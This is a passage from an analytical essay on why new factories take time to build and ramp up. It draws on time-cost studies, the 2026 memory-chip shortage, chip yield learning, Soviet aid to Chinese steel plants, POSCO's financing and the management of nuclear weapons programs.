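The same problem can arise with parts. Denain and Rivière found that most robot components are plentiful. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that allows a small motor to lift a heavy limb. Even if no other industry bought reducers, current world output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Reducer makers can probably expand faster than chipmakers, because reducer factories don't need clean rooms.

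### How far money buys time

A firm can build a plant faster by paying for night shifts, extra cranes and air freight. It can also order equipment before the design is final and accept that some of it will be wrong. Each further month saved tends to cost more than the last, and some work cannot be sped up no matter how much the firm spends.

Teece used a curve with these properties in his study of time-cost tradeoffs:

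C = V × exp(φ / (t/α − 1)).

Here C is the cost of the project and t is its duration. The minimum possible duration is α, and the cost rises without limit as t approaches it. V is the cost that the project approaches when nobody is in a hurry, φ (phi) sets how strongly haste raises the cost, and exp is the exponential function. The time-cost elasticity at any point on the curve is

elasticity = φ × (t/α) / (t/α − 1)².

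Take a plant with a minimum duration of 18 months, an unhurried cost of $1 billion and a φ of 0.25.

| Duration (months) | Cost ($ billion) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.28 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 1.65 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 2.12 | 3.0 |
| 21 | 4.48 | 10.5 |

Shortening the plant's construction time from 36 months to 27 costs about $40 million for each month saved. Cutting it from 24 months to 21 costs nearly $800 million per month saved, and no amount of spending can cut it to 18.

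Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied the tradeoff between time and cost in 29 product innovations. Teece estimated the same tradeoff for 20 projects in which firms set up plants abroad with American technology. Finishing sooner raised the cost, and the elasticity of cost with respect to time tended to be higher for large projects, for large firms and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially. Both studies relied on managers' estimates of what their projects would have cost at other speeds.

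*Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated time-cost elasticities for 459 actual oil and gas investments made around the world between 1997 and 2010, and found that only 12 percent faced the tradeoff that Teece's curve describes. About 88 percent could have been both faster and cheaper. Finishing a month sooner would have saved the average project $6.3 million.

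Part of the disagreement comes from the shape of the curve. As long as φ is positive, cost keeps falling as the project gets longer, even if the plant takes a century to build. Fitting answers to this curve therefore could not have shown that a project was so slow that its cost rose. In reality, an owner pays for site offices, hired cranes and interest every month, whether or not anyone is working.

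When asked what it would cost to finish sooner, the managers probably also pictured the same well-run project with more overtime. But in the project records, some crews stood idle because a drawing or a valve had not arrived.

Both results could be right. Suppose the plant in the table is badly run, takes 36 months and costs $1.9 billion. Better management could cut that to 27 months and $1.65 billion, but shortening the project further to 24 months would add $470 million. The oil and gas companies would mostly have been at the first stage, while the managers in the surveys were describing the second. The projects also differed, since a refinery usually relies on familiar technology, and Teece found the highest elasticities where the technology was new.

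I would still not take the $6.3 million as the price of speed.

Rock under the site, a strike or a late design change can make a project both slower and more expensive, so slow projects would look wasteful even if nobody could have hurried them. Good managers may also finish both sooner and more cheaply, in which case the saving comes from their skill rather than the speed. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found better results in firms with more management experience, and in richer and more stable countries. Statistical controls can allow for such differences, but not for problems that nobody recorded. A cleaner test would need projects whose deadlines moved for reasons unrelated to how the work was going.

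A chip plant takes nearly twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan, and Blaschitz told Semiconductor Digest that it costs about twice as much. Telling the same contractors to work faster would not halve the American cost. But so many of the oil and gas projects looked wasteful that there is probably a good deal of waste in ordinary construction.

### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

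Memory chip makers have recently had plenty of money and eager customers, and they already know how to make the product. Their difficulty in expanding therefore shows the physical part of a delay fairly directly.

In September 2025, Micron expected its new Idaho plant to produce its first wafers in the second half of 2027. By December, it had raised its planned capital spending for the fiscal year to about $20 billion, sped up its equipment orders and moved the date up to mid-2027 (MarketBeat, 2025). This brought the expected date forward by at most six months, and the plant was already under construction.

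Memory chip prices rose much faster than output. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new plants to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028, two to three years after the price began to rise. Micron's chief executive said that a new plant's output becomes meaningful only a few quarters after its first wafers (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*).

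In November 2026, Micron's customers were getting about half the DRAM (computers' main working memory) they asked for. The company does not plan to move machines into its new Hiroshima plant until the second half of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). Micron has blamed the slow growth in supply on long construction times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, permits and the need for more energy infrastructure.

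A company can still get more of the existing chips by paying more. Team Group, a Taiwanese firm that sells memory products, could not get enough chips under its supply contracts. Herbst reported that it bought the rest on the open market, where prices were 30 to 50 percent higher. These purchases helped Team Group but did not increase the world's supply of chips.

Construction time explains only part of the shortage. IDC (2026), a market research firm, also pointed to deliberate restraint by the large producers, which put advanced products and profit ahead of volume. They have some reason to be careful, since a company that orders a plant at the height of a boom has to guess what prices will be when the plant opens. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, while Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported that investors were already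 worrying about oversupply. Customers have taken on some of that risk by committing to future purchases. By June 2026, Micron had signed $100 billion of such agreements, according to Li (2026), in *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*.

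## Learning to run the plant

A new plant's first products are often unfit to sell. Suppose the pump maker's first housings come out of the mould with cavities in the metal. The engineers cut a few open and find the cavities in the thickest part of the wall. They suspect that the metal sets last there, so they move the channel through which it enters the mould, cast another batch and cut some of those open too. If the cavities are still there, the engineers need another idea. Once the cavities are gone, they go on to the next fault, perhaps a leaking seal.

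A ramp consists of many rounds like this one. The engineers can't do them all at once, because some faults stay hidden until worse ones are fixed. A pump that leaks within an hour never runs long enough for anyone to notice that its bearing overheats after a week.

### Fast and slow starts in South Korea

South Korea set up several heavy industries with foreign technology in the 1970s, and the time they took to ramp up production varied greatly. The table shows the operating rates of some of the plants at various times after start-up, as a percentage of design capacity. Vinyl chloride is the raw material for the plastic PVC, and POSCO is the country's largest steelmaker.

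| Plant | Design capacity per year | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene, Ulsan | 50,000 tons | 71 | 94 | 98 | 113 | 139 | 131 | 98 |
| Vinyl chloride, Ulsan | 60,000 tons | 40 | 64 | 69 | 93 | 92 | 103 | 86 |
| Polyethylene, Yeocheon | 100,000 tons | 69 | 38 | 12 | 75 | 63 | 115 | – |
| Vinyl chloride, Yeocheon | 150,000 tons | 11 | 22 | 54 | 63 | 76 | 87 | – |
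| POSCO steelworks, first stage | 1.03 million tons | 50 | 72 | 104 | – | – | 110 (6 years) | – |
| Diesel engines | 24,000 engines (one shift a day) | – | – | – | 7 | 11 | 68 | 63 |

POSCO's first stage passed its design capacity within six months. The second stage was 50 percent larger and reached full output in 80 days, presumably because many of the staff had already run the first. The polyethylene plant at Ulsan was close to full output after two months and later ran at 139 percent of design capacity, so design capacity is a planning figure that a plant can exceed.

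The diesel engine plant was at 7 percent after a year and 68 percent after five. Part of the difference is probably due to the product. A polyethylene plant is mostly pipes, compressors and a reactor, and its designers settle much of the process when they choose this equipment. The operators then have to keep temperature, pressure and flow within limits. An engine has hundreds of parts, which different workers and suppliers machine to fine tolerances. If an engine has 300 parts and 99 percent of each kind are good, only about 5 percent of engines assembled from uninspected parts will have no bad part, compared with about 74 percent if 99.9 percent of each kind are good.

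Weak demand could also explain the engine plant's slow start. The plant was making engines at a rate of about 1,700 a year after one year, 16,000 after five and 15,000 after ten. The workforce had twice as much experience in the tenth year as in the fifth, so something other than skill was probably limiting output by then.

If customers would have bought 16,000 engines a year from the beginning, the plant was making only about a tenth of what it could sell after its first year, and the factory or its suppliers caused most of the lag, whereas the factory caused none of it if customers wanted only 1,700. The order book could show which case is closer to the truth, but output figures can't. Because some of the lag may have come from low demand, five years is an upper limit on the time the workforce needed to learn to run the plant at 68 percent.

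The polyethylene plant at Yeocheon shows more clearly why output shouldn't be treated as a measure of skill. It ran at 69 percent of capacity after one month and 12 percent after six. The operators can't have forgotten how to run it, so a breakdown, a shortage of raw material or a lack of buyers must have reduced output.

### Yield and the number of runs

Chip plants offer a better measure, because they test every chip. If defects fall on the silicon wafer at random, the share of chips that work is

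Y = exp(−A × D),

where Y is the yield, A is the area of a chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A chip of one square centimetre made at one defect per square centimetre has one defect on average, but some chips have two or three and others have none. The share with none is exp(−1), or 37 percent. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, it is 90 percent.

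Suppose a plant starts at one defect per square centimetre and needs to get down to 0.1. Each production run takes three months, and the engineers learn enough from it to remove a fixed share of the remaining defects.

| Runs completed | Months | Yield if each run removes 30% of defects | Yield if each run removes 50% of defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 6 | 61% | 78% |
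| 3 | 9 | 71% | 88% |
| 4 | 12 | 79% | 94% |
| 5 | 15 | 85% | 97% |
| 6 | 18 | 89% | 98% |
| 7 | 21 | 92% | 99% |

At 30 percent per run, the engineers need seven runs, or 21 months. At 50 percent, they need four runs, or 12 months. The general rule is

number of runs = ln(D₀/D₁) / −ln(1 − r), rounded up,

where D₀ and D₁ are the starting and target defect densities, r is the share of defects that each run removes and ln is the natural logarithm.

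Better diagnosis saves nine months in this example by making three runs unnecessary, but it does not make any run shorter.

Yield also depends on chip size. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, yield is 90 percent for a chip of one square centimetre but 67 percent for a chip of four. At one defect per square centimetre, the larger chip's yield is 2 percent. The same plant with the same staff can therefore look nearly ready or hopeless depending on the size of the chips it makes.

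Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips intact than the formula predicts. The formula covers only chips on finished wafers. If the plant breaks or scraps a tenth of its wafers during production and 80 percent of the chips on the rest work, 72 percent of the chips it started will work.

A low yield makes each working chip more expensive because the cost of the wafer is spread over fewer of them. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, estimated this extra cost for eight processes that chipmakers used to make four-megabit memory chips in the early 1990s, assuming that each wafer cost $1,000 to make. In most of these processes, a working chip never cost over $14 more than at the plant with the best yield.

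One process started far worse. In its second month, each working chip cost $1,466 more than at the best plant. A chip cost about $15 on average before counting failures, so only about one in a hundred can have worked. By the eleventh month, its yield was as good as any in the group.

Starting production late cost even more than starting with a faulty process. By the time these eight processes came into use, the chip's price had fallen by $93 to $112 from its 1989 level. A chipmaker therefore has good reason to begin volume production before its engineers understand the process well, and to fix the faults while it sells what it can.

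The length of the ramp alone is a poor measure of skill. One plant may reach full yield in six months because its engineers are good, and another because its engineers first spent an extra year in a development plant. A fair comparison has to count the time in development as well as the ramp.

### Tracing a fault

A chip passes through more than a hundred main steps, made up of hundreds of separate operations. Many of these rely on craft knowledge, and changing one step can upset another. A manager told Appleyard and colleagues that every new group of steps "will have at least one major problem to solve".

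Some chip defects come from dust and others from steps that stray outside their tolerances, such as an etch that runs a little too long. A speck of dust usually ruins one chip, but a bad etch can ruin every chip on the wafer. Out-of-tolerance steps are the more serious problem in a new process because engineers do not yet know which settings matter.

To find out whether a new setting raises the yield, engineers try it on some wafers, keep the old setting on others and compare the results. But yields also vary from wafer to wafer for no known reason. Suppose the new setting raises the yield from 40 to 44 percent, while individual wafers typically vary by 10 percentage points. The engineers need about 50 wafers at each setting before the difference is twice its standard error, a common test of whether a result is more than luck. If the wafers vary by only 5 points, 13 at each setting are enough.

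*Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* used detailed yield data from five chip plants to simulate the same controlled experiment in each. Random variation was high in all but the best of them. Engineers in a steady plant can therefore learn more from an experiment than equally capable engineers in an erratic one. This helps explain why plants that start well tend to stay ahead.

The length of a run also depends on equipment and logistics, as well as chemistry. Appleyard and colleagues describe a memory-chip maker, under the pseudonym Supreme Technologies, whose development plant had only one each of several critical machines, so experiments had to queue. The company also sent its test chips abroad for packaging, where staff gave such small batches low priority, and reliability tests could not begin until the chips came back.

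A second machine or a stricter packaging manager would have shortened each round without any advance in understanding.

Supreme had also set itself a very hard task, because about 90 percent of the steps in its process were new, compared with a more typical 50 to 55 percent. It planned to have the process running in its development plant within two years. After 18 months it replaced almost the whole team, and the new team needed another year and a half, so the project finished about a year late. The managers later concluded that they should have tried some of the new steps on an existing product first.

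### Practice or engineering

Economists often describe this kind of improvement with a learning curve, in which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total number made doubles. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) used quarterly data from individual firms to study seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992, and found an average learning rate of 20 percent.

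At that rate, a plant with steady output would cut its unit cost by 20 percent between the first month and the second, another 20 percent by the fourth, and again by the eighth and the sixteenth. After 16 months the unit cost would be 41 percent of its starting level, and the next 20 percent cut would take another 16 months.

A plant that has made more chips has usually also had more months of engineering, so the learning curve would look much the same even if engineering accounted for all the improvement. The curve therefore isn't good evidence for its literal reading, which is that people learn to run a plant only by running it, and could learn faster by making more chips but not by thinking better.

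Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that yields improved because engineers deliberately worked to improve them, not as a by-product of production volume. In an earlier version of the analysis, which Appleyard and colleagues summarize, defects fell faster when managers assigned more engineering effort to experiments and problem-solving. The data came from a Berkeley research project whose records of starting defect levels and rates of improvement cover 36 new processes at 18 plants.

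If Hatch and Mowery are right, faster thinking could shorten more of the ramp than the learning curve suggests, because two plants can make the same number of wafers and learn different amounts from them. Production runs would still be necessary, since the engineers needed wafers to experiment on.

The engineers' time was also scarce. When a plant took on a new process, its engineers moved to it from older processes, which then improved more slowly. A plant with plenty of engineers, or of some substitute for them, could improve both at once.

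Plants that began with many defects usually did not catch up, especially when they used the most advanced processes, so the memory-chip process that recovered within a year seems to have been an exception. Know-how spreads slowly between firms through hiring and publications, and few experienced people or publications are available for the most advanced processes.

Some of what engineers learn applies only where they learned it. Hatch and Mowery found that firms lost part of this knowledge when they moved a process from development to the factory. Firms did better when they had a separate development plant, put it close to the factory and used identical equipment in both.

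The instructions that come with a new process help explain the loss. They describe the settings that worked, often one step at a time, but rarely list all the failed experiments. According to Appleyard and colleagues, those details may exist only in an engineer's notebook or memory. When something goes wrong at the new site, a newcomer with perfect instructions may spend weeks trying a remedy that somebody rejected a year earlier.

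Appleyard and colleagues also followed a maker of logic chips, under the pseudonym Multiplex Electronics, that worked hard to avoid this. It reused at least 70 percent of the steps and equipment from one generation of process to the next. It developed each process in a plant big enough for commercial production, and brought engineers from the receiving factory there for six months to a year. The engineers returned with a thick binder that included a section on failure patterns.

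Multiplex expected the receiving factory to come within 1 percent of the first plant's yield at the time of transfer. It aimed for 0.2 defects per square centimetre by then, which would give a one-square-centimetre chip a yield of 82 percent. It took about six years to get equipment copied this exactly across the company.

An experienced chipmaker moving its own process between its own plants still thought it worth sending people for months, whereas a latecomer usually has to get its knowledge from outsiders. Comparing two companies with different products can't show how much time Multiplex's methods saved.

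*Learning, Knowledge Transfer, and Technology Implementation Performance*, the study of memory-chip plants that treats building and ramping as one period, found that projects abroad took longer than projects at home. This fits the idea that know-how is hard to transfer over distance, though unfamiliar builders and foreign permits would have the same effect. Projects also took less time when rivals had better technology, up to a point, so part of the time an ordinary project takes may reflect a lack of urgency.

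### Soviet machines with and without Soviet training

One could measure the value of know-how by giving some plants new machines, others the same machines plus training, and the rest neither. China came close to doing this by accident in the 1950s. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows 304 Chinese steel plants from 1949 to 2000.

In 1950 China signed a treaty of alliance with the Soviet Union, which agreed to help it build a large set of industrial complexes. These were known as the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. The steel plants were to be copies of 14 Soviet plants. Each Chinese plant would receive modern machines and, separately, a team of Soviet experts who would stay for about three years. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, taught supervisors planning and quality control, and showed technicians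 how to operate the machines.

Both the machines and the experts came late. Soviet factories lacked the capacity to fill the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of the equipment. The experts first had to learn to use machines that were new even in the Soviet Union, and their translators had to learn Chinese. Meanwhile, the Chinese plants started up with old domestic equipment.

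The alliance then broke down, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union abruptly withdrew its experts and stopped sending machines. By then, 98 of the steel plants had received both machines and training, 91 only machines, and 115 neither.

An ordinary comparison of trained and untrained plants would be weak evidence of what training does, because governments tend to send their best advisers to the plants they expect to do best. Giorcelli and Li argue that in this case the delays determined what each plant received. The Soviet Union had planned to send all three groups equipment of about the same value at about the same time. In the year before the machines arrived, or should have arrived, the groups had nearly equal output, productivity and numbers of engineers. They were also about the same distance from coal, and their output had followed similar trends over the previous five years.

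China also had little opportunity to direct the help to the projects it favoured. The machines were for copies of particular Soviet plants, the experts had trained on particular machines, and the translators each knew the vocabulary of one project.

Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each supposed to get a copy of the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire wrecked the one for Taiyuan, and no replacement came. Soviet experts reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but they had to go home before they got to Tangshan.

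The American economist Gardner Clark visited the plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan in the early 1960s. At Baotou he found systematic quality control and good steel. Tangshan had the same modern equipment but lacked knowledge, for a political reason. Its workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount. Taiyuan still ran on its old machines.

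The pattern in the statistics is similar but less dramatic. For the first two years, plants with new machines but no training did not make significantly more steel than plants with neither. Their lead then grew to 12 percent in the seventh year, shrank, and was no longer significant after 20 years.

After two years, plants with both machines and training were making 7.9 percent more than plants with only machines. The gap widened to 19.1 percent after 20 years and 48.7 percent after 40. The productivity gap grew similarly, from 7.6 percent after two years to 46.4 percent after 40.

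These percentages suggest that training saved roughly three years. The trained plants were 7.9 percent ahead of the plants with old equipment in the second year. If the machine-only plants' lead over the plants with old equipment grew evenly from nothing in the second year to 12 percent in the seventh, it would have reached 7.9 percent a little after the fifth year. Some of the trained plants' early gain may have come from the experts themselves, who would often still have been on site.

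Training first helped people run the machines they had, and later helped them replace those machines. The 40-year figure reflects the later effect rather than the ramp. Soviet steel technology was among the best in the world in the 1950s, but much of it was out of date by the late 1960s. Trained plants were much more likely to adopt newer methods, such as blowing oxygen through molten iron and casting steel in a continuous strand. They also set up research laboratories and training schools, and gradually employed more engineers and skilled technicians. Machine-only plants were no more likely to upgrade than plants that had received nothing.

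The early gains came from fairly ordinary practices. The experts showed workers how to measure the chemical composition of molten metal in two minutes instead of 50, so they could correct a batch while still making it. By the fifth year, the planned share of maintenance was 15 percentage points higher in the trained plants than in the machine-only ones, and the share of available hours lost to unexpected stoppages was 18 points lower. The trained plants also scrapped about 7 percent less steel, and by the twentieth year about 16 percent less.

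The two-minute test is an exception to the rule that knowledge reduces the number of rounds but not their length. The chemistry of steel did not require most of the 50 minutes. A latecomer's waiting times can include a good deal of unnecessary delay that only an experienced outsider would recognize.

Giorcelli and Li considered several other explanations. The three groups did not differ significantly in government funding, allotted materials, turnover of local officials or exposure to the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to speed up industrialization from 1958. Excluding Manchuria, where Japan had built steelworks before 1945, changed the results little. In other industries, where the records begin only in 1985, firms with training had 41.5 percent more value added that year than firms with machines alone.

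The data are weaker than the study's design because they come from annual reports in a planned economy, where managers had reason to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li point out that the reports were for internal use, that other steelmakers checked them and that customers could see how much steel arrived. Exaggeration would also cancel out if all three groups did it equally, but trained managers might have been better at paperwork.

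Some of the numbers look odd. The table of starting conditions lists average output as about 600 million tons of steel per plant, more than the whole world made in a year at the time. If this is a mistake in the units, it would not affect percentage comparisons. It is harder to explain why output varied by only 3 or 4 percent from plant to plant when workforce size varied by 20 to 30 percent. Giorcelli and Li attribute the uniformity to the similar old equipment all the plants used. That may be right, but real factories seldom match so closely, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

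The study also doesn't show what training would have achieved without new machines, because no group received training alone. The machine-only plants had unusually few ways to make up for the training they missed. China was under a Western embargo until at least 1978, so they could not hire consultants from Germany or Japan. A latecomer with access to other teachers would probably lose less by missing such training.

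*The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* found a similar pattern in the wood industry of Soviet Karelia, which borders Finland. The industry recruited more than 5,000 North American specialists around 1930, and its productivity rose substantially and stayed higher. The gains depended on how skilled the local workers already were and on whether they and the specialists shared a language. The Soviet team bound for Baotou did not share a language with the workers there, and part of its delay was the time its translators needed to learn Chinese.

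## Time lost to organization, finance and politics

The institutional part of the delay is the time lost to organization, finance and politics. A pump maker may know how to make its pumps and have a builder and a trained crew ready, but it can still lose years because no bank will lend it the money, the town has not approved the site, its managers keep changing the design, or a foreign government forbids the sale of a machine the company needs.

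Financial, political and organizational problems delay a project in different ways. A lack of money stops nearly everything, because suppliers want a deposit before they start. A missing permit stops only the work that needs it, so the engineers can go on designing. Under poor management, work continues, but people repeat it or rush it and have to start again. An embargo forces the firm to find another supplier or make the machine itself.

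### POSCO's search for money

Finding the money for the first stage of the South Korean steelmaker POSCO took years, whereas the stage took about six months to reach its design capacity.

*Case Study of POSCO* (Lee and Lee, 2009) reports that Korean governments had wanted an integrated steelworks, which turns iron ore into finished steel on one site, since 1948. The military government that took power in 1961 planned a mill that would make 250,000 tons of pig iron a year. According to *포항제철 설립의 정치사회학* (Chang, 2013), it considered paying for the mill with a share issue and money recovered from businessmen accused of profiteering, and it approached Korean industrialists in Japan, but none of this worked.

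Part of the delay was deliberate. Trade officials wanted to put light industry and exports first, and they persuaded South Korea's leader, Park Chung-hee, to drop the mill from the priorities of the five-year plan that began in 1962. According to Horikane (2006), *1970年代韓国の重化学工業化と日韓経済協力*, the mill became a priority again in the next plan, which the government settled in 1966.

That year a group of Western companies led by the American engineering firm Koppers formed a consortium called KISA. In October 1967 it signed a contract for a steel mill with a capacity of 600,000 tons a year. The partners planned to settle the loans in 1968 and finish the mill in 1972. The government chose a site at Pohang, on the east coast, and founded POSCO in April 1968, before anyone had lent the money.

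The KISA consortium never raised the $100 million it needed to start, according to The Korea Times (2011). In March 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to postpone building the mill because its steel would cost far more than the world price. The American Export-Import Bank refused to lend that spring, and the consortium collapsed in the autumn.

Park Chung-hee had already called in the Japanese ambassador in early June 1969 to ask for help, as *1969년 포항제철 건설비 조달을 위한 한일 교섭 과정과 박태준의 역할* (배, 2018) established from the records. Japanese ministers agreed in August, and the two governments signed a funding agreement on 3 December.

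Japan had promised South Korea $500 million in grants and government loans when the countries restored relations in 1965, and the Koreans now diverted some of this money to the mill. By Horikane's figures, Japan supplied $31 million in grants, $46 million in government loans, $52 million from its export-import bank and $38 million in commercial credit. POSCO dates the start of construction to 1 April 1970, and the full steelworks opened in July 1973.

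The share of the delay that went to finance depends on when the clock starts.

| Start of the clock | Months until the funding agreement | Months from the agreement to the opening | Share before the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five-year plan, January 1962 | 95 | 43 | 69% |
| Contract with KISA, October 1967 | 26 | 43 | 38% |
| Founding of POSCO, April 1968 | 20 | 43 | 32% |

The 69 percent overstates the time lost to finance alone, because the government chose to do other things first in some of those years. The 1967 contract is a better starting point, since the government had committed to a particular mill by then. From that date, South Korea spent a little over two years looking for money and about three and a half years preparing for and building the mill.

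Removing the money trouble would have saved less than 26 months. KISA planned to settle the loans by the end of 1968 and finish the mill in 1972. The actual mill opened seven to 18 months later than planned, with 70 percent more capacity. KISA might also have missed its date for other reasons.

The Koreans also used the wait to learn. According to Abe (2025), in *浦項製鉄所建設における日本からの技術学習*, none of POSCO's founding staff had seen an integrated steelworks when the company began. In 1968 they hired advisers from three Japanese steel companies to help check KISA's design, and the advisers found more than 100 problems. POSCO then sent 22 people to train in Japan, all before there was money for a mill.

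KISA had planned a mill without coke ovens, so POSCO would have had to import all its coke. The planned rolling mill would have made coarse, scaly sheet. In mid-1969 a Korean committee drew up a new plan that corrected these faults and raised the capacity to 1.03 million tons. Five of the eight people who planned the equipment had taken part in the review of KISA's design. As in the invented plant, some of the learning took place during the search for finance, so the time it took was not visible as a separate delay.

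Accounts differ on the lenders' motives. POSCO's founding head, Park Tae-joon, recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *Empire of steel* that the World Bank had considered South Korea incapable of having an integrated mill. Chang argues that the United States opposed the project for political reasons and used the international lenders to stop it. As evidence, he notes that the World Bank accepted the economics of the mill in October 1969, only seven months after rejecting them.

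But the mill's design had changed a good deal in those seven months. Abe's account suggests that the World Bank had sound reasons to doubt the old design, so the Bank's change of mind doesn't show much about American pressure.

Politics clearly affected the decision in Tokyo. Japanese officials advised against the loan almost until the ministers met, citing the rules on the 1965 money, likely trouble in parliament, and the opposition of the World Bank and the United States. The ministers overruled them. Japan was then negotiating with the United States for the return of Okinawa, whose American bases helped protect South Korea. Horikane thinks the government wanted Korean goodwill while it settled the terms. The improved design made the mill easier to justify, but that alone might not have secured the money in six months.

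### Permits and embargoes

Getting permission for a project can take a long time even when nobody objects. In *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines*, the Council on Environmental Quality (2020), an office of the American president, reviewed 1,276 full environmental impact statements that federal agencies completed between 2010 and 2018. The statements took four and a half years on average, with a median of three and a half. Many factories don't need such a statement, and some of the time goes to surveys that engineers would want anyway.

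How long a review delays a plant depends partly on the order of the steps. A firm that needs three years to raise its money and three to get its permit may be able to do both at once. But lenders often want to see the permit before they commit, and then the firm waits six years. A government can therefore save a project years by changing the order of the steps, even if no office works faster.

An embargo can delay a factory by holding up a machine that would otherwise have arrived early. Suppose the pump maker's building will be ready in 24 months, and an embargo forces the firm to spend 48 months building a grinding machine that it could have imported in 12. The factory is then 24 months late. If a middleman can find a used machine in 30 months, the delay falls to six months.

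An embargo may also cut off repairs, spare parts and advice, which matter most during the production ramp-up. Many Chinese steel plants lost this kind of support when the Soviet experts left in 1960.

Pressure on suppliers can fail if a few of them ignore it. In April 1970, the month POSCO began construction, Chinese premier Zhou Enlai announced that China would not trade with companies that invested heavily in South Korea. Several big Japanese trading houses then withdrew from the committee that promoted business with South Korea. Horikane found that the only large firms at the committee's March 1971 meeting came from the Mitsubishi and Mitsui groups. Those groups were supplying POSCO's rolling mill and blast furnace, and work continued.

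### Nuclear projects and their managers

Poor management is harder to date than a loan or an embargo, because people keep working throughout it. The political scientist Jacques Hymans looked for its effect by comparing how long different countries took to build nuclear weapons.

In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counted 17 countries that had started a dedicated nuclear weapons project. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by the time he wrote, after about 17 years on average. One would expect the later projects to have gone faster, since much of the science had become public and most of these countries already had a research reactor when they started.

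The dates of the later projects come from Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. He counts from the decision to pursue a weapon to the first successful test, the first usable weapon or the abandonment of the project.

| Country | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Succeeded |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Succeeded |
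| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Succeeded |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 by 2011 | Unresolved in 2011 |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

The average of 17 years is based on three very different projects, and without North Korea it would be 11.5 years. The fall in the success rate is better evidence of a change, although the dates of secret projects are uncertain and Hymans himself warns that all lists of such projects are unreliable.

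He blames the way political leaders treat experts. In countries with what the sociologist Max Weber called legal-rational institutions, rules and custom discourage leaders from overruling experts on technical questions. In "neopatrimonial" countries, officials depend on the ruler's favour and expect him to interfere. Scientists there learn to avoid blame, and their work gets worse as the ruler pushes harder.

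According to Hymans, Iraq's nuclear project began well, with scientists angry and determined after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control. He made teams compete and repeat work that others had finished. When progress seemed slow, he ordered changes of method that made much of the earlier work useless.

In 1987 Kamel asked an engineer, Mahdi Obeidi, how long it would take to get a machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive part cracked in its first test.

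The deadline did not shorten any of the steps, and it led people to skip some that they later had to go back and do. Because of it, Obeidi's colleagues also learned to hide bad news, which makes every later schedule less reliable. Iraq spent about $1 billion over roughly ten years without producing the material it needed for a weapon.

Libya bought a complete set of equipment for its nuclear weapons project from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which should have saved it years of design and manufacture. But when international inspectors arrived after Libya gave up the project in 2003, they found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. An American government commission concluded that a country able to buy the parts may be unable to "put them together and make them work".

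Hymans takes the crates as a sign of bad management. They could equally mean that Libya had too few engineers, or that the staff were waiting for other parts. In either case, some of the lost time would belong to the cognitive or physical part of the delay. Whatever the reason, buying the equipment clearly did not save Libya the years others had spent making it.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

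Export controls might explain the slowdown better than management does. Hymans replies in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that controls and inspections were weak until the early 1990s, while the slowdown began around 1970. His dates partly support him, since six of the ten later projects had ended by 1991, and only two of them had succeeded.

But even without a strong system of controls, governments could obstruct a project. In the 1970s the United States persuaded France to drop sales of nuclear plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea gave up its project under heavy pressure from the United States, its most important ally, so it seems wrong to blame the failure on South Korea's managers. Pakistan's project took 18 years. The projects that ran longest, in Libya, North Korea and Iran, also continued well after the controls became strong.

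Military strikes account for less of the lost time. Hymans argues that the 1981 raid on Iraq turned a vague nuclear ambition into a real project, and that American bombs in 1991 mostly missed the nuclear sites. Israel's 2007 strike on Syria, however, does seem to have set Syria's project back. Iraq's project ended because the country lost a war and had to admit inspectors, so nobody knows how long it would have taken otherwise.

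Some observers think Iraq was within months of success in 1991. Hymans replies that its workers were by then exhausted and divided, and that Saddam had probably lost faith in them. He also thinks the project could not realistically have had another quiet decade, since Saddam's own character led him to invade Kuwait. Hymans answers the question of whether Iraq would have succeeded, but not how many of its lost years Kamel caused.

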